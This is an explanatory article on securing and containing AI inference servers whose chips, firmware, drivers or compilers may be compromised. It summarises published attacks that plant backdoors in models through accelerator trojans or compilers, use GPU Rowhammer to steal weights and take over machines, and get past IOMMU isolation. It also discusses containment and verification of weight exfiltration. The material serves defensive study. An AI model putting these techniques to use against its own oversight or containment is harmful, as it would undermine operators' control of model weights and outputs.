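# Containing AI systems on untrusted hardware and firmware

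## What it means to distrust the layers beneath an AI system

Containing AI systems on untrusted hardware and firmware is a field of computer security concerned with AI models that run on machines whose chips, built-in software or operating systems may be faulty or under an attacker's control. Most security software assumes those parts work correctly. A virus scanner, for example, relies on the processor to execute its instructions correctly and on the operating system to return the true contents of a file. Designs in this field avoid some of those assumptions by isolating the untrusted parts, restricting what can leave the machine, and checking results on other equipment.

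The layers beneath an AI system warrant distrust because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are valuable and may attract highly capable attackers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, values the investment behind a frontier model's weights in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for defences that could plausibly stop the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of published research. Such attackers can also target the layers below the operating system. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that attackers move to lower layers as defenders put more work into software.

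### One server, from the bottom up

Answering users' requests with a large language model is called inference. In a single server that does this work, the lowest layer is the chips: a central processor, memory, a network card and several accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs that do most of the model's arithmetic.

The next layer is firmware, the software stored in a device that starts and controls it. Several components of a server have their own firmware. Bartock and colleagues list the boot firmware, the management controller, the cards on the server's internal bus and the accelerators among the places where an attacker can modify it. The management controller is a small separate computer that administrators use to restart, monitor and reinstall the machine remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* singles out these controllers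 and the systems that manage firmware because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

The operating system sits above the firmware and shares the machine among programs. Often a hypervisor sits beneath the operating system, running several virtual machines on one computer and keeping them apart. Both are large programs. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most such servers, has more than 40 million lines of code, according to an article cited in *FlexServe* (2026). That paper describes a system for running language models on phones, and the system's design treats the kernel as untrusted. The operating system controls each device through code called a driver. A compiler and a set of numerical libraries turn the model's operations into instructions for the accelerator. Serving software takes in requests, groups them and returns text. The model is the top layer,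 and the layers beneath it handle it as data: a very large file of numbers, with a list of operations to perform on them.

A program near the top of this stack works with files and addresses that the layer below constructs, and never accesses a disk or memory chip directly. This is why, as King, Chen and colleagues argue in *SubVirt*, whichever side controls the lower layer, attacker or defender, has a fundamental advantage.

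Suppose the server's operator wants to know whether someone has altered the model's weights. A checking program reads the weights file, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and compares it with the known value. But the program reads the file through the operating system's kernel, and a compromised kernel can return the original file to the program while loading a modified one onto the accelerator. The check then passes even though the weights in use have been altered. Moving the check into the kernel only shifts the problem, because a compromised hypervisor could give the kernel false data in the same way.

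However, an attacker who controls a lower layer must still work out what the data there means before doing anything precise. King and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between software beneath an operating system, which works with disk blocks, network packets and raw memory, and software inside it, which works with files, connections and variables. Techniques for recovering the meaning exist, but they require knowledge of the system above, which makes subtle attacks harder than crude ones.

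An attack can also start in the software and reach the hardware. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) sketch an attack that needs only a malicious prompt to begin. The prompt triggers a bug in a software library, which causes rapid repeated access to certain rows of memory. The resulting electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows that hold the model's weights, and the model then gives wrong answers. So a design that distrusts the hardware cannot simply trust the model and the serving software instead.

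### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break a security guarantee. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce a security policy. The 1992 definition is broader because it includes components that enforce no policy. For example, a network card enforces no policy, but if its firmware can read all of the server's memory, the secrecy of the weights depends on that firmware, even if nobody intended it to.

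Calling a component "trusted" here means that the guarantee fails if the component does, not that the component is reliable. This is a reason to keep the set of trusted components small.

One way to shrink the trusted base is to separate doing a job from checking it. Lampson and colleagues give the example of a computer that decides whether to grant someone access to a file. Collecting the evidence may mean searching databases and querying distant servers, all of which might be compromised, but a very simple algorithm can then check that the evidence justifies access. If the evidence is digitally signed, the trusted base includes only the checking algorithm, the encryption and the keys, not the databases and networks.

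They note that in every design of this kind, components outside the base can still do damage. For example, a failed database may prevent the system from granting access that it should have granted. The design accepts this loss of service, but the system must never grant access that it should have denied. They call this property "fail-secure".

### Thompson's compiler

Working out what belongs in the trusted base is harder than it looks. The standard illustration is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. It describes how he altered a C compiler, which translates source code into the binary code that a machine runs. Whenever the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that inserted both alterations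 whenever the compiler recognised that it was compiling a new copy of itself. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and removed every trace from the source. From then on, the compiler put a back door in the login program and both alterations in each new copy of itself, even though the source code for both programs was clean.

Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted code. He chose the compiler for convenience, but the same attack would work in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and it gets harder to detect at each lower level. Auditing the source code of the inference server's software therefore doesn't show what the compiler did to that code. An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture refers readers to a countermeasure in a later doctoral dissertation, but defenders who read only the source would still miss the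 attack.

### Three things to protect

Security guarantees are usually divided into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Davidad, a researcher who works on mathematical proofs about software, explains the three in *flexHEG*, a talk on secure AI hardware. Confidentiality means that nobody can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation.

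On the inference server, stealing the weights breaches confidentiality, and moving them out of the system is called exfiltration. Altering outputs breaches integrity. For example, a corrupted library could make a coding assistant insert a security flaw whenever it works for a particular company. If malicious firmware keeps the accelerators from starting, the service halts and loses availability.

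The trusted base depends on which property is being protected. *TZ-LLM* (2025) presents a design for running language models on phones while keeping the model's parameters secret. It uses a feature of Arm processors that splits the chip into a secure world and a normal one. Its stated trusted base consists of the processor's isolation hardware, the low-level monitor that switches between the worlds, the accelerator, and the secure world's operating system, accelerator driver and inference program. It excludes the phone's ordinary operating system, applications and full accelerator driver. This trusted base is for confidentiality only, as the design treats denial of service as out of scope. For availability, the ordinary operating system must also be trusted, because it could prevent the model from running.

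The properties also differ in how a victim learns of a breach. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, observed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) that a program that does its job badly leaves its customer with incorrect outputs as evidence, while a program that leaks data usually leaves no sign. With language models, incorrect outputs can also be hard to notice. A user who asks for an essay or a piece of code has no correct answer to compare it with, so a slightly altered output can pass as an ordinary one unless someone looks for the change.

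### Prove it, have it attest, or contain it

The most ambitious way to deal with a component that may be bad is to prove it correct through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Davidad argues that HACMS, a US defence research programme of the 2010s, showed that software free of exploitable bugs is possible, and that in software a sufficiently capable defender wins. He says that only labour remains, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 (a small operating-system kernel) and verifying them, and he expects AI to make that labour cheap. Banerjee and colleagues judge it unfeasible to verify large AI codebases because there is too much code, the libraries interact in ways that are hard to model, and the deployments keep changing. IFP, a think tank, adds that the codebases of leading AI laboratories can reach billions of lines.

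These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a verified kernel is small and stable, and the survey criticizes everything stacked on top of it. Even a complete proof would cover only the properties in the specification and would assume that the hardware behaves as modeled. Davidad himself is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack.

Attestation requires less. It is a signed statement from hardware about which code and configuration it is running. Bartock and colleagues describe the usual construction, a chain of trust, in which each piece of firmware hashes the next piece before handing over control. A remote party can later compare the recorded hashes with the expected ones. The chain has to start with a "root of trust" that is trusted implicitly. They advise keeping this root as small as possible. Building it into unchangeable hardware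 makes it harder to subvert but impossible to patch.

A matching hash identifies the code but does not establish that the code is good or that it will stay uncompromised while running. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes to protect users' prompts with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the hypervisor. After verification, the design treats that virtual machine as an extension of the user, which places a lot of trust in it. *RealmEye* (2026), which concerns the Arm version of the same technology, points out that such a machine still runs a full operating system and network services. An intruder who gets in through one of those can steal weights, alter results and hide the traces. Worse, shielding the machine from a hostile hypervisor also blocks the security monitoring that would normally run in the hypervisor.

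The remaining response is containment, which means assuming that the component is compromised, limiting what it can reach, change or reveal, and checking its work from outside. In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) concluded from the compiler lecture that important systems need independent limits on what they can do, because nobody can establish that they are clean. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies containment to language models, using a separate verification server to check a sample of the inference server's outputs.

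Ron Minnich, a software engineer at Google, argues in *Hardware that is Less Untrusted* that nobody can build on a foundation compromised at every level, and that the only remedy is to start again from the logic gates. If one attacker controls every level of every machine, including the machine that does the checking, he is right and containment fails. Containment needs at least one component that the attacker does not control. His argument is therefore strongest as a case for making that component open to inspection, which is a far smaller project than rebuilding a data centre's accelerators.

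Real designs combine these responses because each has different limits. Proof is practical for a small component, attestation lets a distant party confirm that the proven component is the one in use, and containment restricts the millions of lines of code that nobody will prove correct. Checking answers would not reveal whether a server is leaking the model's weights, because it may do so while computing every answer correctly. Keeping the weights secret therefore requires limits on what can leave the system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines formal methods for critical components with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND concedes that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

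### The confinement problem

Lampson's 1973 note is the founding text on limiting what information can leave a program. He asked how a customer who must give private data to a service, a program written by somebody else, can stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. His standard allowed confinement to stop some programs from working, but required that no program be able to leak data, however it was written.

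Lampson's examples of leaks range from the obvious to the obscure. The service can keep the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can also encode a few bits in the bill for its work, or open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same files. It can vary its load on the machine so that a program running alongside can read the message from the slowdowns. He sorted these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

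He derived his rules from the examples. A confined program must keep no memory between calls. Forbidding it to call any other program would then make it safe, but this is impractical because even ordinary memory management involves the supervisor (today's operating system). So he allowed it to call programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. The customer must determine in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the supervisor must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much leaks instead.

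Lampson's model of confinement doesn't fit an inference server well. The operator hands the weights to a stack of software and hardware that needs them for every computation, and the stack's legitimate channel is the stream of answers to users. Lampson could limit a bill to a few bits of information by restricting its form, but restricting the answers that tightly would make the service useless.

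His solution also requires the customer to trust the supervisor, because the program that enforces confinement is not itself confined. He thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Later designs also depend on a trusted component. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists as its first assumption that the verification server executes its own code correctly. This is easier to believe of the verification server because its code can be simple and slow, people can watch every change to it, and separate teams can run isolated copies. An attacker who already controls the inference server now has to compromise the verification server too. That is a real gain, though it also makes the verification server the obvious next target. Containment moves trust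 to a smaller component but never removes it, so for any such mechanism it matters which components must still be trusted, and for which of the three properties.

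## How hardware, firmware and system software fail or are subverted

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on each layer beneath a model, from the chips to the compiler, and hardware also produces wrong results without an attacker. The access an attacker needs varies widely. An attacker needs access to a chip's supply chain to plant a circuit in it, but may need only an ordinary user account on a machine to flip bits in its graphics card's memory.

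### Trojans in accelerators

A hardware trojan is malicious circuitry added to a chip during design or manufacture. Attackers have many opportunities to add one. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on trojan detection, notes that most chip companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and AMD, design chips but outsource manufacturing. Design files also pass between suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, the companies that combine those blocks, and the factory.

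When a chip is manufactured, the model an attacker wants to sabotage usually doesn't exist yet. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, solved this with a trojan that stays inactive until someone programs it after the chip is deployed. They put it in a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The accelerator can't hold a whole model, so it fetches the weights from shared memory in portions. The trojan, located in the circuit that fetches them, replaces certain portions with the attacker's weights before the computation starts.

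The target was a model that recognises traffic signs. Because the trojan has little memory, the researchers searched for a backdoor that needed very few altered weights, and settled on 30. The altered model classified a stop sign carrying a patch that covered 6.25% of the image as a right-of-way sign about 78% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about 94%, the same as the clean model's after conversion to the accelerator's number format. The trojan increased the circuit's size by 0.24% and did not slow inference.

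Hashing the weights file would not reveal this integrity failure, because the file is genuine and the swap happens after the last point at which software can read the weights.

The attack requires a lot of access. Someone must tamper with the design or manufacturing, and someone must later reach the deployed device, extract the model and load the altered weights. Warnecke and colleagues think this is realistic for nation-states and multinational corporations. In their demonstration, they loaded the altered weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, which an attacker could not do with a fixed chip. They argue that the design would carry over to fixed chips such as Google's TPU, but they did not build one.

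Later work made the added circuit smaller by moving part of the attack into the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) alters a model so that up to three of its neurons produce unusually high values when a trigger appears in the image. The model on its own still classifies the image correctly, so a scan of the model finds no backdoor. On the tampered chip, one small circuit reads a few bits of those neurons' values, and another changes the final scores when the values cross a threshold. The attack succeeded every time on three standard image datasets, and the circuits added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. The paper covers custom accelerators for small devices and explicitly excludes commercial GPUs.

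Tests before deployment miss such circuits for several reasons. Testers feed a chip a tiny share of its possible inputs, so they are unlikely to hit the trigger. They have no clean copy to compare the chip with if the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan. Measuring the chip's area and power doesn't reveal an addition smaller than the normal variation between chips. The trojan may also have no effect until after testing. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), a malicious supplier alters the multiplication circuits so that they wear out early and start causing errors only after the chip has passed its factory tests.

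Some of these reasons rest on argument more than experiment. Amgain and colleagues call their trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests on it because they judged the available methods impractical. *SALTY* presents a more optimistic view of detection. Its tool looks for suspicious structures in a circuit without needing a clean copy, and its developers compared it with seven other detection techniques on more than 15 standard benchmark circuits. But analysing a design can't reveal a change that the factory makes afterwards. Finding such a change would require imaging the finished chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstructing the circuit and recognising the malicious part. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice, and even a state that could afford it could examine only a few chips.

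They see more promise in comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software. A mismatch would show that something is wrong, though it would not identify the trigger.

Design mistakes can also survive until deployment. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined one module of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator, including the parts that read and write memory. In simulation it forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had the right to make them, and the remaining request was for an unmapped address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that this is exploitable. The module is safe if the surrounding system filters requests first, but that filter is then part of the trusted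 computing base, whether or not its designers know it.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

The attack that Banerjee and colleagues sketched uses Rowhammer to flip bits. Rowhammer is an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory drains charge from the rows beside it, and researchers have exploited it in the memory of ordinary processors for over a decade.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. The attacker runs ordinary user-level programs on a GPU that several customers share by taking turns. The attack caused eight bit flips across four memory banks on the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Lin et al. found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on the A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory.

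A few bit flips can do serious damage because of how computers store weights. A 16-bit floating-point number uses five of its bits for an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip in each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy from between 57% and 80% to below 0.5%. Flips in the bits that hold the number's digits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

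GPUHammer broke only integrity, and the attack was crude because people are likely to notice a model that is almost always wrong. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also broke confidentiality by aiming the bit flips at page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations and keep programs apart. An unprivileged program on an A6000 corrupted its own page table and gained access to all of the card's memory. The researchers used this access to read secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model.

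They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library while the library was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the same five image models fell to about 0.1%, and running times changed by less than 7%. The weights were intact, so hashing them would not have detected the change, even if they had been read directly from the card.

#### Whether the IOMMU and error correction helped

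The IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can read or write, is the standard defence against a compromised card. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, take over the whole computer only if the IOMMU is off. BIOS settings leave it off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU confined the card to the areas of main memory that NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the operating system's kernel, had set aside for communication. But the driver was written on the assumption that only the card's own management firmware and memory unit could write to those areas, so it used values from them without checking. By overwriting these values, Lin and colleagues corrupted the kernel's memory and gained full control of the machine. They found dozens of places where the driver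 relied on this assumption. The attacker must also learn some kernel addresses by other means.

Error-correcting code (ECC) remained effective for longer. It stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. GPUHammer and GPUBreach both assumed ECC was off. This is a fair assumption for many rented cards, since ECC on the A6000 slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on as the main defence, and doing so stopped the attacks known at the time.

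That advice is now out of date. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to access the attacking rows much more intensively. GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, while GPUThor produced about 114,000 on the same model and 378,000 on the A5000. At that density, some flips land in the same block. Across four card models with ECC off, the researchers counted 387 double flips, which ECC could detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it could fail to detect.

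With ECC turned on in the A6000, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until a reset. The attack also escalated a program's privileges despite ECC. When three bits flip, the hardware can "correct" the data to a wrong value without any warning. Even after detecting a double flip, the card keeps running for about ten milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

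An operator might notice this attack, because the card counts the errors it corrects and retires rows with uncorrectable ones. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, or 512 overall, it flags itself as defective. But the operator might mistake these signs for ordinary wear and replace the card.

All the cards with demonstrated bit flips use GDDR6 graphics memory. The accelerators in large AI data centres, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on GPUs with HBM when they wrote *GPUBreach*. This is only weak evidence that those accelerators are safe, because earlier laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer* flipped bits in HBM2 chips. Newer memory chips also have built-in error correction that can hide single flips from both researchers and users. The step from a compromised card to a compromised kernel doesn't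 depend on the memory type, because the fault is in the driver.

### Management controllers and microcode

Firmware flaws can give an attacker control beneath the operating system without a physical attack. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed one in MegaRAC, the management-controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker who could reach the controller's management interface over the network bypass its login. The attacker could then control the server remotely, install malware, alter firmware or stop the machine from starting. Such control threatens all three guarantees, and the operating system is unlikely to notice because the controller is a separate computer. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

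Microcode, at a still lower level, is the internal code that defines how a processor carries out its instructions. Manufacturers issue signed updates to fix errors in it. In early 2025 Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how several generations of AMD's Zen processors checked those signatures. The flaw let them write updates that the processors accepted as AMD's own. In their demonstration, an update made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Encryption software that relied on that instruction alone would then generate predictable keys.

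An attacker can exploit the flaw only after gaining administrator control of the machine. The flaw matters most for designs meant to protect against a hostile administrator, such as the trusted execution environments in these processors. Software can't reliably detect altered microcode, because any check runs on the altered processor. Loaded microcode is lost when the machine restarts, so an attacker would have to reload it each time.

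Device firmware is open to the same kind of tampering if nothing verifies it. Thunderspy, an older attack that Lin and colleagues review, let an attacker with physical access rewrite the unverified firmware of a computer's Thunderbolt controller and use it to reach main memory.

### Compilers and libraries

Thompson's altered compiler put a backdoor in a login program whose source code was clean. A compiler for machine-learning models can likewise put a backdoor in a clean model. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) presented an early example, in which neither the training data nor the original model contains the backdoor. Other researchers have inserted backdoors during quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, and through the software that runs the model.

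*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes attacks on FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained neural network into an accelerator circuit for an FPGA. The assumed attacker can modify the compiler but has no access to the user's model or training data. A rogue developer could make such modifications, as could anyone who compromised a component of the compiler's build environment.

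Late in the process, FINN turns its description of the network into code for a circuit. The altered tool adds a few lines to the code for the last layer, which produces the score for each possible answer. The added circuit counts inferences and changes the scores when the count reaches a set number, which was five in the experiments. It can then change them at every fifth inference or at every inference from then on. The model and its weights remain unchanged.

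The most severe version reduced a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12%, and that of a classifier of small colour photographs from 84.19% to 10.00%. Both tasks have ten classes, so this is about as accurate as random guessing. Speed stayed close to normal, and the design used at most 6.71% more logic elements.

FINN's own check compares the generated accelerator's output with that of the original model, but it uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. Running a few hundred inputs without a reset would have exposed this trojan. An attacker could set the counter to a million, though, and Ahmed and colleagues note that a higher count or a smaller change to the scores would be harder to catch. A bigger test set therefore makes the attacker wait longer but can't rule out a trojan. That would take evidence that the compiled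 circuit always computes the same function as the model.

The networks in this experiment were small, with 12 layers at most, and FINN serves a niche. But any process that checks a model and then transforms it has the same weakness unless somebody also checks the transformed version. In GPUBreach, the attacker achieved a similar result by altering the arithmetic library after it was loaded into memory, which even an uncompromised compiler and a full audit of the compiler's output would not have prevented.

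### Errors without an attacker

Hardware also corrupts results by accident. In silent data corruption, a fault makes a processor produce a wrong result without signalling an error. ECC protects data in memory, but not much of a chip's other circuitry. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes silent errors in GPUs to faults in this unprotected logic. It describes simulations of such faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU, which took three million simulator-hours and were done partly because many earlier studies had assumed what the errors would look like.

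Public figures on how often silent corruption occurs come from a few large companies. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) says Meta found it in about one in 1,000 machines across its fleet. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites one report that silent corruption disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and another that Meta recorded six such incidents in 54 days of model training.

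Meta's run, for the Llama 3 model, used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in that period. Silent corruption caused about one interruption in 70, or one incident for every 400 years of GPU time. This rate is tiny per chip and is a problem only because the run used so many chips. The true rate could be higher, because Meta could count only the corruption it noticed. Both companies' training figures date from before 2025, and newer clusters are larger.

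*LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that AI training pushes chips close to their limits and can expose defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would probably miss.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption* injected faults during the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU, and found that the effect of a fault depended on the position of the affected bit, the type of computation and the stage of execution. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful. Some fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. An operator who watches only for sudden jumps in the training statistics would therefore miss some of the most harmful errors. When faults were frequent, unprotected training failed to converge, but the method proposed in *TrainSDC* brought results close to those of fault-free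 training.

Accidental faults matter for security partly because an attack can be mistaken for one. Amgain and colleagues observe that a trojan that acts rarely would look like a random hardware glitch, and investigators would have to rule out an ordinary failure before they could suspect sabotage. A check that compares results avoids this difficulty because it can catch a wrong answer whatever the cause.

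The table sets out what each attack or fault requires and whether software higher in the stack could notice it.

| Layer | Access needed | Effect | Could software above notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip (trojan by Warnecke and colleagues) | A role in design or manufacture, then access to the deployed device | Wrong answers when a trigger appears | Not from the weights file; possibly by comparing outputs with a software run |
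| GPU memory, ECC off (GPUHammer and GPUBreach) | User-level code on the same GPU | Ruined accuracy, stolen weights, control of the machine | A large drop in accuracy, yes; theft of weights, probably not |
| GPU memory, ECC on (GPUThor) | User-level code on the same GPU | Crashes and escalated privileges | Crashes and error counts, yes; triple flips, no |
| Management controller (MegaRAC flaw) | Network access to the management interface | Control of the server, including its firmware | Unlikely, because the controller is a separate computer |
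| Processor microcode (AMD signature flaw) | Administrator control of the machine | Altered behaviour of processor instructions | Not reliably, because the check runs on the same processor |
| Compiler (trojan by Ahmed and colleagues) | Ability to modify the compiler | Wrong answers after a set number of inferences | Only if tests of the compiled version run past the trigger count |
| Any chip, by accident | None | Occasional wrong results, sometimes lasting damage to a model in training | No error signal; repeated or checked computation can reveal it |

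## Isolating processors, devices and drivers from one another

Isolation limits how far an attacker who controls one part of a server can spread to the rest. The GPUBreach attack started on a graphics card and took control of the operating system's kernel, because the card, its driver and the kernel share memory. Isolation fixes in advance which memory and communication paths each part can use, and these limits are enforced by hardware or software that the part can't change.

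### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

A network card writes incoming data directly to main memory so that the processor doesn't have to spend time copying it. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and storage controllers and GPUs use it too. Unless restricted, a device with DMA can read or overwrite anything in main memory, including the kernel's data. *Thunderclap*, a study of malicious peripherals by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, points out that this makes the device part of the operating system's trusted computing base. In the 2000s, attackers used the DMA-capable FireWire port to take passwords and disk encryption keys from a computer's memory.

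The IOMMU sits between devices and main memory and checks each request. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions of it, and the open specification for RISC-V processors sets out the steps in detail. Suppose a GPU in the inference server has finished a batch of answers and needs to write them to main memory:

1. The GPU sends a write request with an address and a number that identifies the device. On PCI Express, the connection that most server cards use, this is a 16-bit number made up of the card's bus, device and function numbers.
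2. The IOMMU uses the number to find the device's entry in a table. The entry points to the page tables for that device.
3. The IOMMU looks up the address in those page tables. They give the matching location in physical memory and the device's permissions there.
4. If the address has no entry, or the entry doesn't permit writing, the IOMMU refuses the request. Otherwise the write goes ahead at the translated location.

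A device that tries to read forbidden memory receives an error instead of data. The IOMMU caches recent translations because a full lookup is slow.

The protection depends on how well the operating system or hypervisor fills in these tables. The RISC-V specification includes a setting called "Bare", which turns off translation. If software chooses it for both stages of the lookup, the device's addresses go straight to physical memory without any check, even though the server has a working IOMMU.

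### What gets past the IOMMU

In 2019, Markettos and colleagues published tests of how well operating systems used the IOMMU. They programmed an FPGA to imitate a common Intel network card so closely that each operating system loaded its usual driver and exchanged traffic with it. The FPGA ran attacks at the same time.

Many systems had the IOMMU off. Only macOS turned it on by default, and most editions of Windows didn't use it at all.

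macOS had other weaknesses. Page tables grant access in blocks of 4 KiB, but macOS stored network traffic in buffers of 256 bytes, so a single block could hold sixteen of them. Some buffers also held the address of a function that the kernel would call when it released the buffer. A card that needed the packet data could therefore change this address too. The researchers worked out the kernel's randomised location from addresses that other drivers had leaked, replaced the function's address with one of their own, and opened a command line with full administrator rights.

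macOS also used a single set of page tables for all devices, so each device could read memory meant for any other. The researchers' card, attached through a Thunderbolt port, read traffic belonging to the computer's built-in network port. This included data from an encrypted connection that the computer had already decrypted.

A device can also keep its access to memory for too long. The operating system should withdraw that access when a transfer ends. If it delays, the device may be able to read the memory after another program has started using it. A malicious card can prolong its access by never reporting that the transfer has finished.

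Performance is the main reason for these shortcuts. A 40-gigabit network card can move up to 60 million packets a second, which Markettos and colleagues estimate could take around 100 million memory operations a second in each direction. Opening and closing a permission for each operation adds a lot of overhead. AI accelerators also move a lot of data, and *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which presents a design for accelerators built into phone chips, cites performance losses of up to 15% to 20% from IOMMU-style checks. Some devices reduce the overhead by caching address translations themselves, under a protocol called Address Translation Services. The device then takes part in the mechanism that is supposed to restrict it, and *Thunderclap* includes this in its survey of vulnerability types.

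Apple, Microsoft and Intel issued updates that partly addressed these findings, so the 2019 results don't describe current systems. But the IOMMU can also fail before the operating system starts. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) reported that boot firmware on certain boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI indicated that DMA protection was active when the firmware had not set up the IOMMU correctly. A malicious card could read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded. Supermicro, which makes servers, said its firmware was unaffected, while the advisory listed the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo as unknown. The attack requires a malicious device physically in the machine, which is hard for an outsider to arrange, but a card that arrived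 with altered firmware would already be in place.

Even a correctly configured IOMMU has to let a device and its driver share some memory, and it doesn't examine what the device writes there. *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), a Light Blue Touchpaper post by the Thunderclap researchers, argued that this shared-memory interface needed the same scrutiny and hardening that kernels had given to requests from ordinary programs. GPUBreach exploited the interface seven years later, showing that at least one major driver still lacked such hardening.

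The IOMMU also has no control over what happens inside an accelerator. Programs that share an accelerator may leave data in its small internal memory, which neither the IOMMU nor main-memory encryption protects. Feng and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let attackers extract information about a model from this memory. It affected products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.

### Moving drivers out of the kernel

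In most operating systems, drivers run inside the kernel, so an attacker who takes over one driver controls the whole machine. Moving the driver into its own virtual machine or process limits what the attacker gains.

Qubes OS, a desktop operating system, runs different tasks in separate virtual machines and uses the IOMMU to assign each peripheral to one of them. The RISC-V specification explains how such an assignment works. Suppose the network card is assigned to a networking virtual machine. The driver there has only that virtual machine's memory addresses to give the card. The IOMMU translates these addresses using page tables that the hypervisor controls, which map only to memory belonging to that virtual machine. The virtual machine's operating system can add its own page tables to restrict the card further, but it can't give the card access to any other memory.

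If the network card's firmware is malicious, it may take over the driver and then the rest of the networking virtual machine. It can then read unencrypted traffic, alter it or cut the connection. It can't read documents open in another virtual machine unless it also exploits a flaw in the hypervisor or in the way the two virtual machines exchange data. If the other virtual machine encrypts its traffic before handing it over, the attacker gets only ciphertext and information such as its timing and size.

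*Thunderclap* did not test this arrangement, and describes it as a related but distinct problem with its own threat model, so its results don't show how well Qubes would hold up. Any such design still depends on the hypervisor setting up the IOMMU correctly and early enough.

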